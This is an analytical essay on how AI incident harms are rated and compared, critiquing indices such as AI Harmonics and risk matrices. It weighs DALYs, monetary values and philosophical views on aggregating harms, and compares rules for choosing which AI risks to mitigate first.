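The worst level is also sensitive to rating errors, which are common. In the pilot study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two experts' severity ratings had a kappa of only 0.31. Suppose a rater has a 10% chance of giving a harmless category a 2 instead of a 1, independently in each category. An incident that is harmless in all ten categories would then have a 65% chance of getting at least one 2, and so an overall rating of 2, while its mean rating would rise by only 0.1 on average.

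Singh proposes a compromise in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification*. The harm with the highest weight sets the base score, and the other harms add half their combined weight, up to a fixed cap. With illustrative weights of 10 for the deaths and 3 for each minor harm, and a cap of 4, the hospital's incident scores 13 and the chatbot's scores 7. More minor harms could not raise the chatbot's score above 7. The cap is meant to stop minor harms from adding up to a severe one, which assumes that no number of minor harms can be as serious as a severe one.

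### Averages over many incidents

Averaging can go much further wrong when it covers whole categories of incidents.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 at level 3 | 99 at level 1 and one at level 4 |
| Deaths | 10 in each incident | 100,000, all in the level 4 incident |
| Total deaths | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Average level | 3.0 | 1.03 |

Incidents in category B killed 100 times as many people as those in category A, but B's average level is about a third of A's. This is partly because the level 4 incident counts for only a third more than a level 3 incident, although it killed 10,000 times as many people, and partly because the 99 harmless incidents lower the average. If an authority began recording harmless incidents in category A as well, and found 900 of them, A's average would fall from 3.0 to 1.2, although nobody would be safer.

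Adding the levels removes the second problem but not the first. The totals are 300 for A and 103 for B, so A still looks worse.

Ordinal ratings can sometimes rank two categories without any arithmetic. One category has the worse distribution, whatever the distances between levels, if its share of incidents at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level. This test can't rank A and B, because A has more incidents at level 3 or above while B has more at level 4 or above.

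With 100 incidents in each category, and level 1 counted as no harm, B is worse only if one level 4 incident outweighs 100 level 3 incidents. The levels don't show whether it does, because an incident with 100 deaths is also level 4, and if that had been B's only fatal incident, A would be worse. The death tolls show immediately which category is worse, so it makes little sense to discard them after the incidents are rated.

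The average severities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* have the same weakness. Competitive dynamics ties with dangerous capabilities because its higher probability at the middle severity levels offsets its lower probability of catastrophe. But if each level were 100 times as bad as the one below, one percentage point of probability at level 5 would matter as much as 100 points at level 4, and dangerous capabilities would rank far above competitive dynamics.

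### The AI Harmonics index

Vei and colleagues designed the AI Harmonics index (AIH) to rank types of harm when nobody has reliable numbers for severity. They tested it on incidents from the AIAAIC repository, which experts had annotated in March and April 2024. The 816 annotations record the type of harm and which of nine groups suffered it, such as users, workers or investors.

These annotations contain no severity ratings. Vei and colleagues instead ranked the nine groups and used a group's rank as the severity of any harm to it. All harms to the same group therefore count as equally severe in the index.

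AIH is constructed like the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Economists order people from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. The Gini coefficient measures how far this plot, called a Lorenz curve, is from perfect equality. AIH replaces cumulative income with severity rank.

Let $f_k$ be the share of a category's annotations that concern the group with rank $k$, and let $M$ be the number of ranks, which is nine here. The curve $\ell$ starts at (0, 0) and joins these points with straight lines:

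$$\left(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_k,\ \frac{k}{M}\right), \quad k = 1, \dots, M$$

AIH is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AIH} = \int_0^1 \ell(x)\,dx$$

A category scores high if most of its annotations concern high-ranking groups. The last column below shows the lowest and highest scores each category could get if the groups were in a different order.

| Type of harm | AIH | Range over all possible orders |
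|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent mitigation. Human rights violations had the highest counts, including 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but rank in the middle. AIH uses shares within each category, so a type of harm with ten annotations can outrank one with a thousand.

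### Where the order of groups comes from

The order from least to most severe is artists and content creators, subjects, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. Vei and colleagues present it "for illustrative purposes only" and invite users of the index to choose their own order. They cite no survey or other evidence for it.

The order is hard to defend as a ranking of severity. "Subjects" are people targeted by a system they have little control over, such as patients, students and immigrants. The man from Atlanta would probably be one of them, so his ten days in jail would count as less severe than an investor's loss. A patient's death would have rank 2, while a false rumour that misled the general public would have rank 9.

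According to a footnote, the analysis uses alphabetical order, but the published order is not alphabetical. In alphabetical order, workers and vulnerable groups would rank highest, followed by the general public and then government. Political harm could then score 0.85 only if it fell mainly on workers and vulnerable groups, which seems unlikely for harms such as election interference. The published order, with government and the public at the top, fits the score much better. The footnote may refer only to how the researchers listed the categories.

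The chosen order makes political harm look almost as severe as any order could, with a score of 0.85 out of a possible 0.86. Reversing the order would change every score to 1 minus its old value, so political harm would fall to 0.15 and rank last, and financial harm would rank first with 0.49.

Vei and colleagues tested other orders by swapping random pairs of neighbouring groups once, twice or five times. The ranking of harms barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But fully reversing an order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, and someone who thought harm to subjects was the most severe would need seven just to move subjects to the top. The test therefore shows that small disagreements about the order have little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't show whether large ones would.

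The same categories also stayed at the top and bottom when up to 80% of the annotations were deleted at random. This suggests that the dataset is large enough to identify those categories, but it is weaker evidence about reporting bias, because unreported incidents are not a random sample.

### Why AIH treats levels as equally spaced

The index is meant to avoid assumptions about the distance between severity levels, but the area under the curve is a simple function of the average rank.

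Between one point and the next, the curve moves right by $f_k$ and rises from $(k-1)/M$ to $k/M$. Its average height over that stretch is $(k - \tfrac{1}{2})/M$, so the area is the width times that height. Adding the areas gives:

$$\text{AIH} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k\,\frac{k - \tfrac{1}{2}}{M} = \frac{\text{mean rank} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{M}$$

For example, if half of a category's annotations concern users (rank 6) and half concern the general public (rank 9), the mean rank is 7.5 and AIH is 7/9, or about 0.78.

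Moving an annotation from rank 1 to rank 2 therefore raises AIH as much as moving it from rank 8 to rank 9. Users don't have to enter numerical severities, but the formula supplies them by treating the ranks as 1, 2, 3 and so on. If someone applied AIH to the five-level scale, category A in the earlier example would score 0.5 and category B about 0.11, so category B, with 100,000 deaths, would again look far less serious.

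Auricchio and Giudici (2025) point out in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* that most conventional distance measures can't be meaningfully applied to ordinal data. Averaging ranks has the same problem.

The result can even depend on levels that contain no incidents. For example, if half the incidents in category X are at level 1 of a three-level scale and half are at level 3, while all those in category Y are at level 2, both categories have an AIH of 0.5. Adding an empty level between 2 and 3 leaves X at 0.5 but lowers Y to about 0.38. Adding it between 1 and 2 instead raises Y to about 0.63, although the incidents and their order are the same in all three versions.

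Vei and colleagues checked AIH against the Criticality Index, an older measure from research on cyber risk, and found close agreement. This is weak support because they also prove that each index is a linear function of the other, so the two must produce the same ranking whatever the data. (The proof works only if the Criticality Index adds up the groups starting with the most severe.) Vei and colleagues attribute the small differences between the scores to AIH's greater emphasis on extremes, but the formula linking the two indices accounts for them completely.

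### How environmental harm came both last and first

Giudici and colleagues then applied AIH to the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 export from the MIT tracker. These incidents do have severity ratings, so nobody had to rank the victims. But the tracker gives each type of harm three ratings (direct, indirect and inferred), and a single AIH score can cover only one of them. Financial harm ranks fourth by direct AIH but first by inferred AIH, so the choice of rating affects the ranking.

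To combine all three, they used Lorenz zonoids, which extend the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once. They illustrated the method with five pairs of numbers: (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 5), (5, 8) and (7, 9). The last pair is 1/5 of the observations but has 7/19 of the first total and 9/29 of the second, and these three fractions are the coordinates of one point. Repeating this for every subset of the five pairs gives 32 points, and the zonoid is the solid shape that encloses them. The more unequal the numbers are, the more the shape bulges.

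For the tracker, the five observations are the five severity levels, and the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each level for direct, indirect and inferred harm. One of the resulting concentration indices, the relative distance-Gini, is:

$$R_D = \frac{1}{2dn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{a_{is}-a_{js}}{\bar a_s}\right)^2}$$

Here $n = 5$ is the number of levels and $d = 3$ is the number of ratings. The number of incidents at level $i$ on rating $s$ is $a_{is}$, and $\bar a_s$ is its average over the five levels.

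The table compares this index with direct AIH. The formula for the mean rank, with six levels from 0 to 5, converts the AIH scores into average levels.

| Type of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct level | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
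| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

The concentration index reverses the AIH ranking, apart from one swap in the middle. Environmental harm moves from last to first, and malicious content from first to last. Another index that Giudici and colleagues calculated, based on the volume of the zonoid, exactly reverses the direct AIH ranking.

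The concentration index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels, regardless of the levels' order. Swapping the counts at levels 1 and 5 therefore leaves it unchanged. The index would be 0.4619 whether all 1,498 incidents were negligible on all three ratings or all were catastrophic.

Environmental harm, at 0.4612, is close to this limit because almost every incident is at level 1. That level also includes incidents with no reported environmental harm, so most incidents at level 1 probably had nothing to do with the environment. Malicious content has the lowest concentration because more of its incidents are above level 1, which spreads them across the levels.

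In these data, the concentration index roughly measures how rare a type of harm is. Giudici and colleagues warn that high values do not "by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", nor that a harm is more common, affects more people or matters more to society. They advise readers to consider the AIH scores and incident details too. They still suggest that the categories with the highest concentration may deserve a closer look in setting mitigation priorities. That advice seems wrong on this evidence, because investigators who followed it would start with the category that has the least recorded harm.

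The AIH ranking is not a good list of priorities either. Malicious content has a higher average level than physical harm mainly because more incidents involve some malicious content. Incidents without injuries lower the average for physical harm, even though that category contains the deaths. A count of incidents at each level, along with the number of deaths, would be more informative and easier to check than any of these indices.

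### Deaths, illness and money in one unit

Adding harms makes more sense if they are in a common unit with real distances between its values. Health economists have one for illness and death, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Researchers developed it for the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1993, and the Global Burden of Disease study uses it to compare the damage that different diseases do. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

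$$\text{DALYs} = \text{deaths} \times \text{years lost per death} + \text{cases} \times \text{disability weight} \times \text{duration in years}$$

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers estimate it largely from surveys in which respondents read about two people's symptoms and choose the healthier person.

In the earlier comparison, the hospital's vision model caused two deaths and 490 unnecessary biopsies a year. If each person who died lost 18 years of life, the deaths account for 36 DALYs. If each biopsy meant a week of discomfort and worry with a weight of 0.05, the biopsies account for about 0.5 DALYs in total. The deaths remain the greater harm even if raters disagree about the weight, because it would have to be more than 70 times as high to reverse the order, and no weight can exceed 1.

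DALYs are less helpful for the romance scam and the wrongful arrest. Ten days in jail adds no DALYs if the man was healthy before and after. Even if each day in jail counted as a day of life lost, the total would be only 0.03 DALYs. The woman's loss of €830,000 doesn't count either, although any depression that followed would. Harm to rights, privacy or democratic institutions also counts only if it makes people ill.

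The unit also involves a value judgement about age. A death at 20 counts as several times as many DALYs as a death at 80. Some people think that is fair because the younger person loses more years of life, while others consider it discrimination against the old.

Money can be used to measure more kinds of harm. Economists estimate what people would pay to avoid a harm or accept as compensation for it. If workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year for \$1,000 more in annual pay, 10,000 of them together receive \$10 million for one expected death. US regulators use figures derived this way to value a prevented death. These figures describe how people trade money against small risks, and few of those workers would agree to certain death for \$10 million.

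Prices are much less reliable for harms that nobody buys or sells. US federal law caps compensation for most people who were unjustly convicted and imprisoned at \$50,000 a year, but the cap limits what the government has to pay and is not an estimate of what freedom is worth to a prisoner. Using it as a price would count ten days in jail as about \$1,400 of harm and make the scam look several hundred times as severe as the arrest.

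How much people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A rich family might pay \$10,000 to keep its medical records private, while a poor family that cares just as much can offer only \$100. Adding up these amounts gives the rich family's privacy 100 times the weight. An analyst can correct for this by using one national value for everyone, as US regulators generally do for deaths, but that value is then a political choice rather than a measurement.

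Converting harms to a common unit is useful when a decision requires a trade-off between them, because it shows how they are weighted against each other and lets others dispute the weights. For a public ranking, it seems better to publish the original quantities as well, such as deaths, days in detention, euros lost and the number of people whose data leaked, so that readers who reject the conversion can redo it.

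### Whether many small harms can outweigh a death

Even with perfect measurements, ranking harms by DALYs means adding up harms to different people, and philosophers disagree about whether this is right. Suppose a chatbot contributes to the death of a 16-year-old who would have lived another 70 years, and also leaves 1,000 users moderately depressed for three months. With a disability weight of 0.4, about what the Global Burden of Disease study uses for moderate depression, the depression comes to 100 DALYs and the death to 70, so the depression ranks first.

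Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He argues that enough mild headaches can be worse than one death, and he supports this unpopular conclusion with the example of speed limits. A lower national speed limit would save lives, and its only drawback would be some inconvenience to a very large number of drivers. Most people don't think governments are obliged to lower the limit as far as possible, so they seem to accept that many small inconveniences can outweigh a few deaths.

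Norcross also relies on a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than some large number of slightly lesser harms, such as severe permanent injuries. Those injuries seem less bad than a much larger number of slightly milder harms, and so on down to headaches. If every step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails or deny that "worse than" carries over.

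T. M. Scanlon takes the opposite view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a worker, Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones right away would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones right away, however many people are watching.

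The reasoning is that people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected. Jones has a much stronger objection to waiting than any single viewer has to the interruption. No one suffers the combined disappointment of a billion viewers, so no one can object on that basis.

Comparing people one by one makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one, since each of the six would have the same complaint if not saved. Scanlon answers that the number of people affected can break a tie between equally serious harms, and considers whether it might also matter when one harm is somewhat less serious than another.

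Alex Voorhoeve develops that middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. A smaller harm is relevant if it would be permissible to spare yourself that harm rather than save a stranger from the larger one. Most people think you may let a stranger die to keep your leg, but not to avoid a headache. So enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

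This agrees with many people's intuitions, and it could be applied to the sexualised images that Grok made of Maddie and others. It would probably be wrong to let a stranger die to prevent one humiliating picture of oneself. If so, one death ranks above three million such pictures on Voorhoeve's view, while on Norcross's view the pictures could outweigh the death. But some victims suffered lasting trauma or feared for their safety, and their claims might pass the test. An assessor would need to know how badly each person was affected, which the total number of images doesn't show.

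The middle position also creates a problem for rankings. Suppose an agency must rank one death, 1,000 lost legs, and ten million broken wrists. Suppose also that lost legs are relevant to a death and broken wrists are relevant to lost legs, but broken wrists are not relevant to a death. The legs then outweigh the death, the wrists outweigh the legs, and the death outweighs the wrists. Each comparison may be reasonable, but no ranking can satisfy all three. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. An agency that takes this view would have to compare the available options for each decision instead of relying on one permanent ranking.

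The dispute becomes harder when nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. Suppose an extra safety check on a chatbot with 100 million users would prevent one death a year but make each user wait five minutes, or about 950 years in total. On Norcross's view, that much waiting could outweigh the death. Comparing the final outcomes person by person favours the check, because no single user's five-minute wait is nearly as bad as dying.

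If every user faces the same risk, though, each can also compare the risk of death with the five minutes the check takes before anyone has died. A one-in-100-million chance of death is worth about 10 cents at \$10 million per death, while five minutes are worth about \$1.67 at \$20 an hour. Every user could reasonably prefer to skip the check, so a one-by-one comparison made in advance gives the opposite result.

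That argument fails if the danger falls on a small group. If the death will occur among 1,000 users in a severe crisis, each faces a one-in-1,000 risk. At the same rate, avoiding that risk is worth \$10,000 to each user, which far outweighs the inconvenience of a five-minute wait.

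## Choosing which harms to mitigate first

The most severe harm isn't always the one to work on first. It may be very unlikely, or nobody may know how to reduce it, while a less severe harm may be easy to fix.

Suppose a safety agency has \$10 million to spend this year, which is enough for one of four projects. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk | Deaths if it happens | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | People exposed | Yearly risk to each person | Expected deaths the project prevents |
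|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 million | 1 in 1 million | 5 |
| Wrong advice from a health chatbot | 200 | 100% | 200 | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Dosing errors by a hospital tool | 5 | 100% | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 |
| Braking fault in a driver-assistance system | 40 | 100% | 40 | 4 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |

Four common decision rules lead to four different projects.

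| Rule | Project | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe first | Power grid | 5 |
| Highest expected harm first | Health chatbot | 10 |
| Bring every risk below a limit | Hospital tool | 4 |
| Prevent the most harm per dollar | Braking fault | 30 |

### Most severe first

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* set out both a test for severity and a rule for setting priorities. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address all its human rights impacts at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The United Nations guide to the principles adds that low probability alone can't justify giving a severe impact lower priority. An agency following this guidance would therefore start with the risk of an attack on the power grid, even though an attack is unlikely.

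The rule makes sense for companies because they usually estimate the probabilities themselves, while other people suffer most of the harm. If a low probability justified delay, a company could put off an expensive safety measure by commissioning an optimistic forecast. The rule only sets the order of work, so the company must still address its less severe impacts afterwards. Under the official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, the rule applies only where there is no specific legal guidance.

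The rule of funding work on the most severe risk first can be very wasteful for an agency with a fixed budget. This year's \$10 million would cut the chance of a grid attack from 0.1% to 0.09%. The attack would still be the most severe risk next year, so the agency might fund the same project again and never fund work on the braking fault.

The clause about delay is easier to defend. The UN guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. If the company takes too long to act, they may have moved away to find other work, which makes it harder to reinstate them.

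The same reasoning applies to the romance scam and the wrongful arrest. Suppose the authorities learn of both cases while the man is still in jail and the woman's last transfer is still in the scammers' account. A bank may be able to freeze the money today but not next week, and the man can't get back any further days he spends in jail. Both cases should come before a more serious harm that will be just as easy to repair in a month.

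### Highest expected harm first

Risk managers usually rank risks by expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that ISO 31000, an international standard, advises ranking risks this way and dividing effort among them in proportion to their expected harm. But the standard itself lets each organisation choose its own criteria.

The case for the rule is that it accounts for both how bad a harm is and how often it happens. The health chatbot comes first because it kills 200 people a year, four times as many as the grid attack kills on average.

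But the size of a harm doesn't determine how much of it the agency can prevent. The chatbot project prevents 10 deaths, while the same money spent on the braking fault prevents 30. Dividing the budget in proportion to expected harm would give the chatbot \$6.8 million and the braking fault \$1.4 million. If each project's benefit rose in line with its budget, the agency would prevent only about 12 deaths in total.

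### A limit for every risk

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sets limits for industrial risks, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. Only the hospital tool exceeds that limit, and the project would reduce its risk to exactly 1 in 10,000.

A limit on individual risk protects small groups whose high risk would not be visible in a national total. The dosing errors cause fewer than 2% of the expected deaths in the table, but each patient's risk is 50 times that of a chatbot user.

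A limit doesn't rank the risks that exceed it. The HSE has a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should have a chance of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The grid attack has a chance of 1 in 1,000, so it exceeds this limit, and both it and the hospital tool are candidates for the money. Spending the \$10 million on the grid attack would still leave its risk far above the limit.

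The MIT Delphi study has the same problem. Its researchers consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is about 2% a year, roughly 100 times the HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people, though the HSE had single industrial sites in mind and the Delphi risks cover the whole world. Even so, 18 of the panel's 24 risks reach 10% under business as usual, so the limit supports doing more about AI risks in general but gives little help in choosing which to address first.

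### The most harm prevented per dollar

Health economists rank treatments by how much health they produce for a given cost. By this standard the braking fault comes first, at about \$330,000 per death prevented, compared with \$1 million for the chatbot, \$2 million for the grid and \$2.5 million for the hospital tool.

The gains from this approach can be very large. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 measures for saving lives in the United States, from medical screening to pollution controls. They estimated that moving money from the least to the most cost-effective measures would save about 60,000 more lives a year. Critics later objected that many of the expensive measures in the data had never taken effect, so there was less money to move than the estimate implied.

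For AI harms, the main obstacle is that nobody has the data for the last column of the table. Thompson lists the feasibility and cost of mitigations among the gaps that MIT's researchers still want to fill. Until someone collects that data, this rule will tend to favour harms with a well-tested fix over harms that nobody has tried to reduce.

Choosing by cost-effectiveness can also be unfair. It would leave 10,000 hospital patients with a 1 in 2,000 risk of death because helping them costs more per life saved. To address this, British practice combines cost-effectiveness with a limit on risk. Companies must bring intolerable risks below the limit, then keep reducing them until the cost of doing so is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. That seems a reasonable model for AI too, provided that few enough risks exceed the limit.

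### Risk matrices

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. Each cell's colour shows its priority, usually from green for low to red for high.

A risk matrix can hide enormous differences in harm. On the MIT scale, an accident with 100 deaths and one with a million deaths are both at level 4. Suppose the first has a 9% chance and the second a 1% chance, and the matrix separates likelihoods above and below 5%. The first accident lands in the higher row and may get the higher priority, even though its expected deaths are 100 × 0.09 = 9 and those of the second are 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000.

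Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that even well-designed matrices can rank risks wrongly. A typical matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When severe harms tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely, its rankings can be worse than chance.

One of Cox's examples uses a risk matrix with four cells, where probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Suppose that the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.1 and severity 0.65 is rated medium because its severity is above 0.5. A risk with probability and severity both at 0.375 is rated low because both are below 0.5. But the expected harm (probability times severity) is 0.065 for the medium risk and 0.14 for the low one. Every risk rated low in this example has a higher expected harm than every risk rated medium, so choosing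 between them at random would give better results than using the matrix.

AI harms probably follow a similar pattern, since minor errors happen all the time and disasters are rare.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the Delphi results, resembles a matrix but has the additional problem that its axes largely repeat each other. The horizontal axis shows a risk's average severity level, and the vertical axis shows the probability of harm at level 3 or above, both calculated from the same five probabilities. A risk that is certain to cause harm at level 3, such as 50 deaths, has an average of 3.0 and a probability of 100%. A risk with an 80% chance of negligible harm and a 20% chance of more than a million deaths has an average of 1.8 and a probability of 20%. The chart marks its upper right corner as needing immediate attention, and the second risk would be far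 from that corner.

The simplest fix is to write the estimated numbers next to the colours. An organisation that wants to keep a grid could also make each step on both axes a factor of ten and rank each risk by the sum of its two levels. This would still sometimes put two risks in the wrong order, but only if their expected harms differed by less than a factor of ten.

### Rare extreme harms

Expected harm is easy to calculate for the braking fault because crashes can be counted, but the 0.1% chance of a grid attack is a guess. At 1%, the attack would account for 500 expected deaths a year and rank first. At 0.01%, it would account for 5 and tie for last.

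How an analyst handles this uncertainty can decide the ranking. Suppose the agency thinks that 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The expected number of deaths is then the average of 500 and 5, or about 250, which puts the grid attack above the chatbot. If the agency instead settled on 0.1%, because it is ten times smaller than one estimate and ten times larger than the other, it would understate the expected deaths at 50.

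As with the Delphi panel's averages, the highest estimate strongly affects the result. If the agency added a third estimate of the chance, 10%, and gave it only a tenth of the weight, expected deaths would rise from about 250 to about 730. So the agency should ask what evidence supports the highest estimate before basing the budget on it.

Very low estimates need the same scrutiny. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the argument behind a tiny probability may itself be wrong:

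$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping to cause a pandemic. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance that the model helps to cause a pandemic if so, the overall chance is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

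Some people think that extreme harms deserve more weight than their expected deaths suggest. One way to do this is to raise the number of deaths, $N$, to a power greater than 1:

$$\text{weighted harm} = p \times N^{\alpha}$$

Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants in effect weight an accident by the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills at least 10 people should have a chance of no more than one in 100,000 a year. For one that kills at least 100, ten times as many, the limit is 100 times lower, at one in 10 million.

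The best argument for giving very large disasters extra weight is that they do damage the death toll doesn't measure. A town can recover from a factory explosion with outside help, but if a whole country loses its hospitals and government, there may be nobody left to help it. Derek Parfit considered the most extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Regulators can also learn from a series of small accidents, but they may have no chance to apply the lessons of an extreme one.

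The main argument against giving disasters extra weight is that dying in a disaster is no worse for the victim than dying alone. The extra weight means accepting more deaths in total, and it makes the choice depend on an arbitrary power. In the agency's table, the chatbot's 200 deaths happen one at a time, so raising the deaths per event to a power doesn't change their weight. Any power above about 1.13 ranks the grid attack above the chatbot, and the Dutch power of 2 gives the attack a weighted harm of 2.5 million, compared with the chatbot's 200. With weights like that, the whole budget could go to a far-fetched scenario involving billions of deaths.

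Counting the wider damage directly seems better. If a grid collapse would also cause 100,000 deaths from hunger and untreated illness, the agency should add them to the 50,000. Other people can dispute that estimate more easily than they can dispute an exponent of 1.13.

### Lessons from software security

For decades, software security teams have had too many severe problems to fix them all. Many teams worked through flaws in order of CVSS severity score.

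Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs and colleagues found evidence that about 5% of the flaws published over roughly a decade had been exploited. A team that starts with the highest severity scores therefore spends most of its time on flaws that nobody will exploit.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to fill this gap. It uses data on recent attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, which runs both EPSS and CVSS, compared two ways of choosing what to fix in October 2023:

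| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws it catches | Share of fixes that attackers made necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule requires about a twentieth of the work that the CVSS rule does, but it misses 37% of the exploited flaws, twice as many. It also leaves out how much damage an attack would do. If a flaw in a hospital's ventilators and one in its canteen menu system were equally likely to be exploited, the rule would give them the same priority, although the hospital would want to fix the ventilators first.

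Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019, replaces numerical severity scores for software flaws with a decision tree. In the version that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses, the branches depend on whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how it would affect essential services and public well-being. Each path ends in one of four decisions, which range from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. The tree combines these factors without doing arithmetic on ordinal levels.

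As with software flaws, a long list of severe possible harms from AI isn't enough to decide what to work on first. But the 5% figure doesn't apply to AI, because most software flaws are harmless until an attacker exploits them, whereas a biased hiring model does harm whenever an employer uses it.

EPSS would also be difficult to copy for AI harms. It learns from frequent, automatically recorded attacks, while AI incident databases depend on what journalists happen to report. A model that learns from past attacks is also of little use for predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened. A security team can often patch a flaw soon after the first attacks elsewhere, but responding after the first case is too late if that case kills a million people.

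A decision tree looks more promising. It might sort AI harms by whether people are suffering them now, whether delay would make them irreversible, whether they could spread quickly and whether a fix exists. The braking fault is already harming people and a fix exists, so the manufacturer should fix it immediately. The grid attack hasn't happened and has no complete fix, so it calls for long-term work on defences. Because the two risks need different kinds of response, they don't have to be ranked against each other.

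### Which risks experts expect mitigation to reduce

The Delphi study roughly indicates tractability, meaning how much a given effort can reduce a harm. Its panel estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. The table covers the risks with published figures for both scenarios.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
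|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI systems pursuing their own goals | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

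Most of these figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives the first figure for environmental harm and the second for false information. It deserves some caution because it wrongly names fraud as the panel's top concern.

Mitigation changes the order of the seven harms. Competitive dynamics ranks sixth under business as usual but has the largest relative fall with mitigation. Environmental harm has the smallest relative fall and ends up level with dangerous capabilities and weapons. Inequality and unemployment also stays high, at 11% after mitigation.

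The researchers warn that they did not study tractability. They suggest three possible reasons for the larger falls: the risks may be easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or a high starting figure may leave more room to fall. High starting figures can't explain everything, because the relative falls would then be about the same, but they range from 29% to 58%. Some of that range may be noise because different experts rated different risks.

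Experts may also have imagined different measures, because the researchers deliberately kept the scenario description short. Someone who pictured an international treaty would expect a larger fall in the risk from competitive dynamics than someone who pictured voluntary guidelines. The paper attributes the risks that stay above 10% to market structure and competition, yet the risk from the race between developers, which is also a form of competition, has the largest relative fall.

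MIT's website for the study is worded less carefully than the paper and presents selected expert comments as views on tractability. One expert calls the centralisation of power the hardest risk to address because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. The argument is plausible, but it isn't an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

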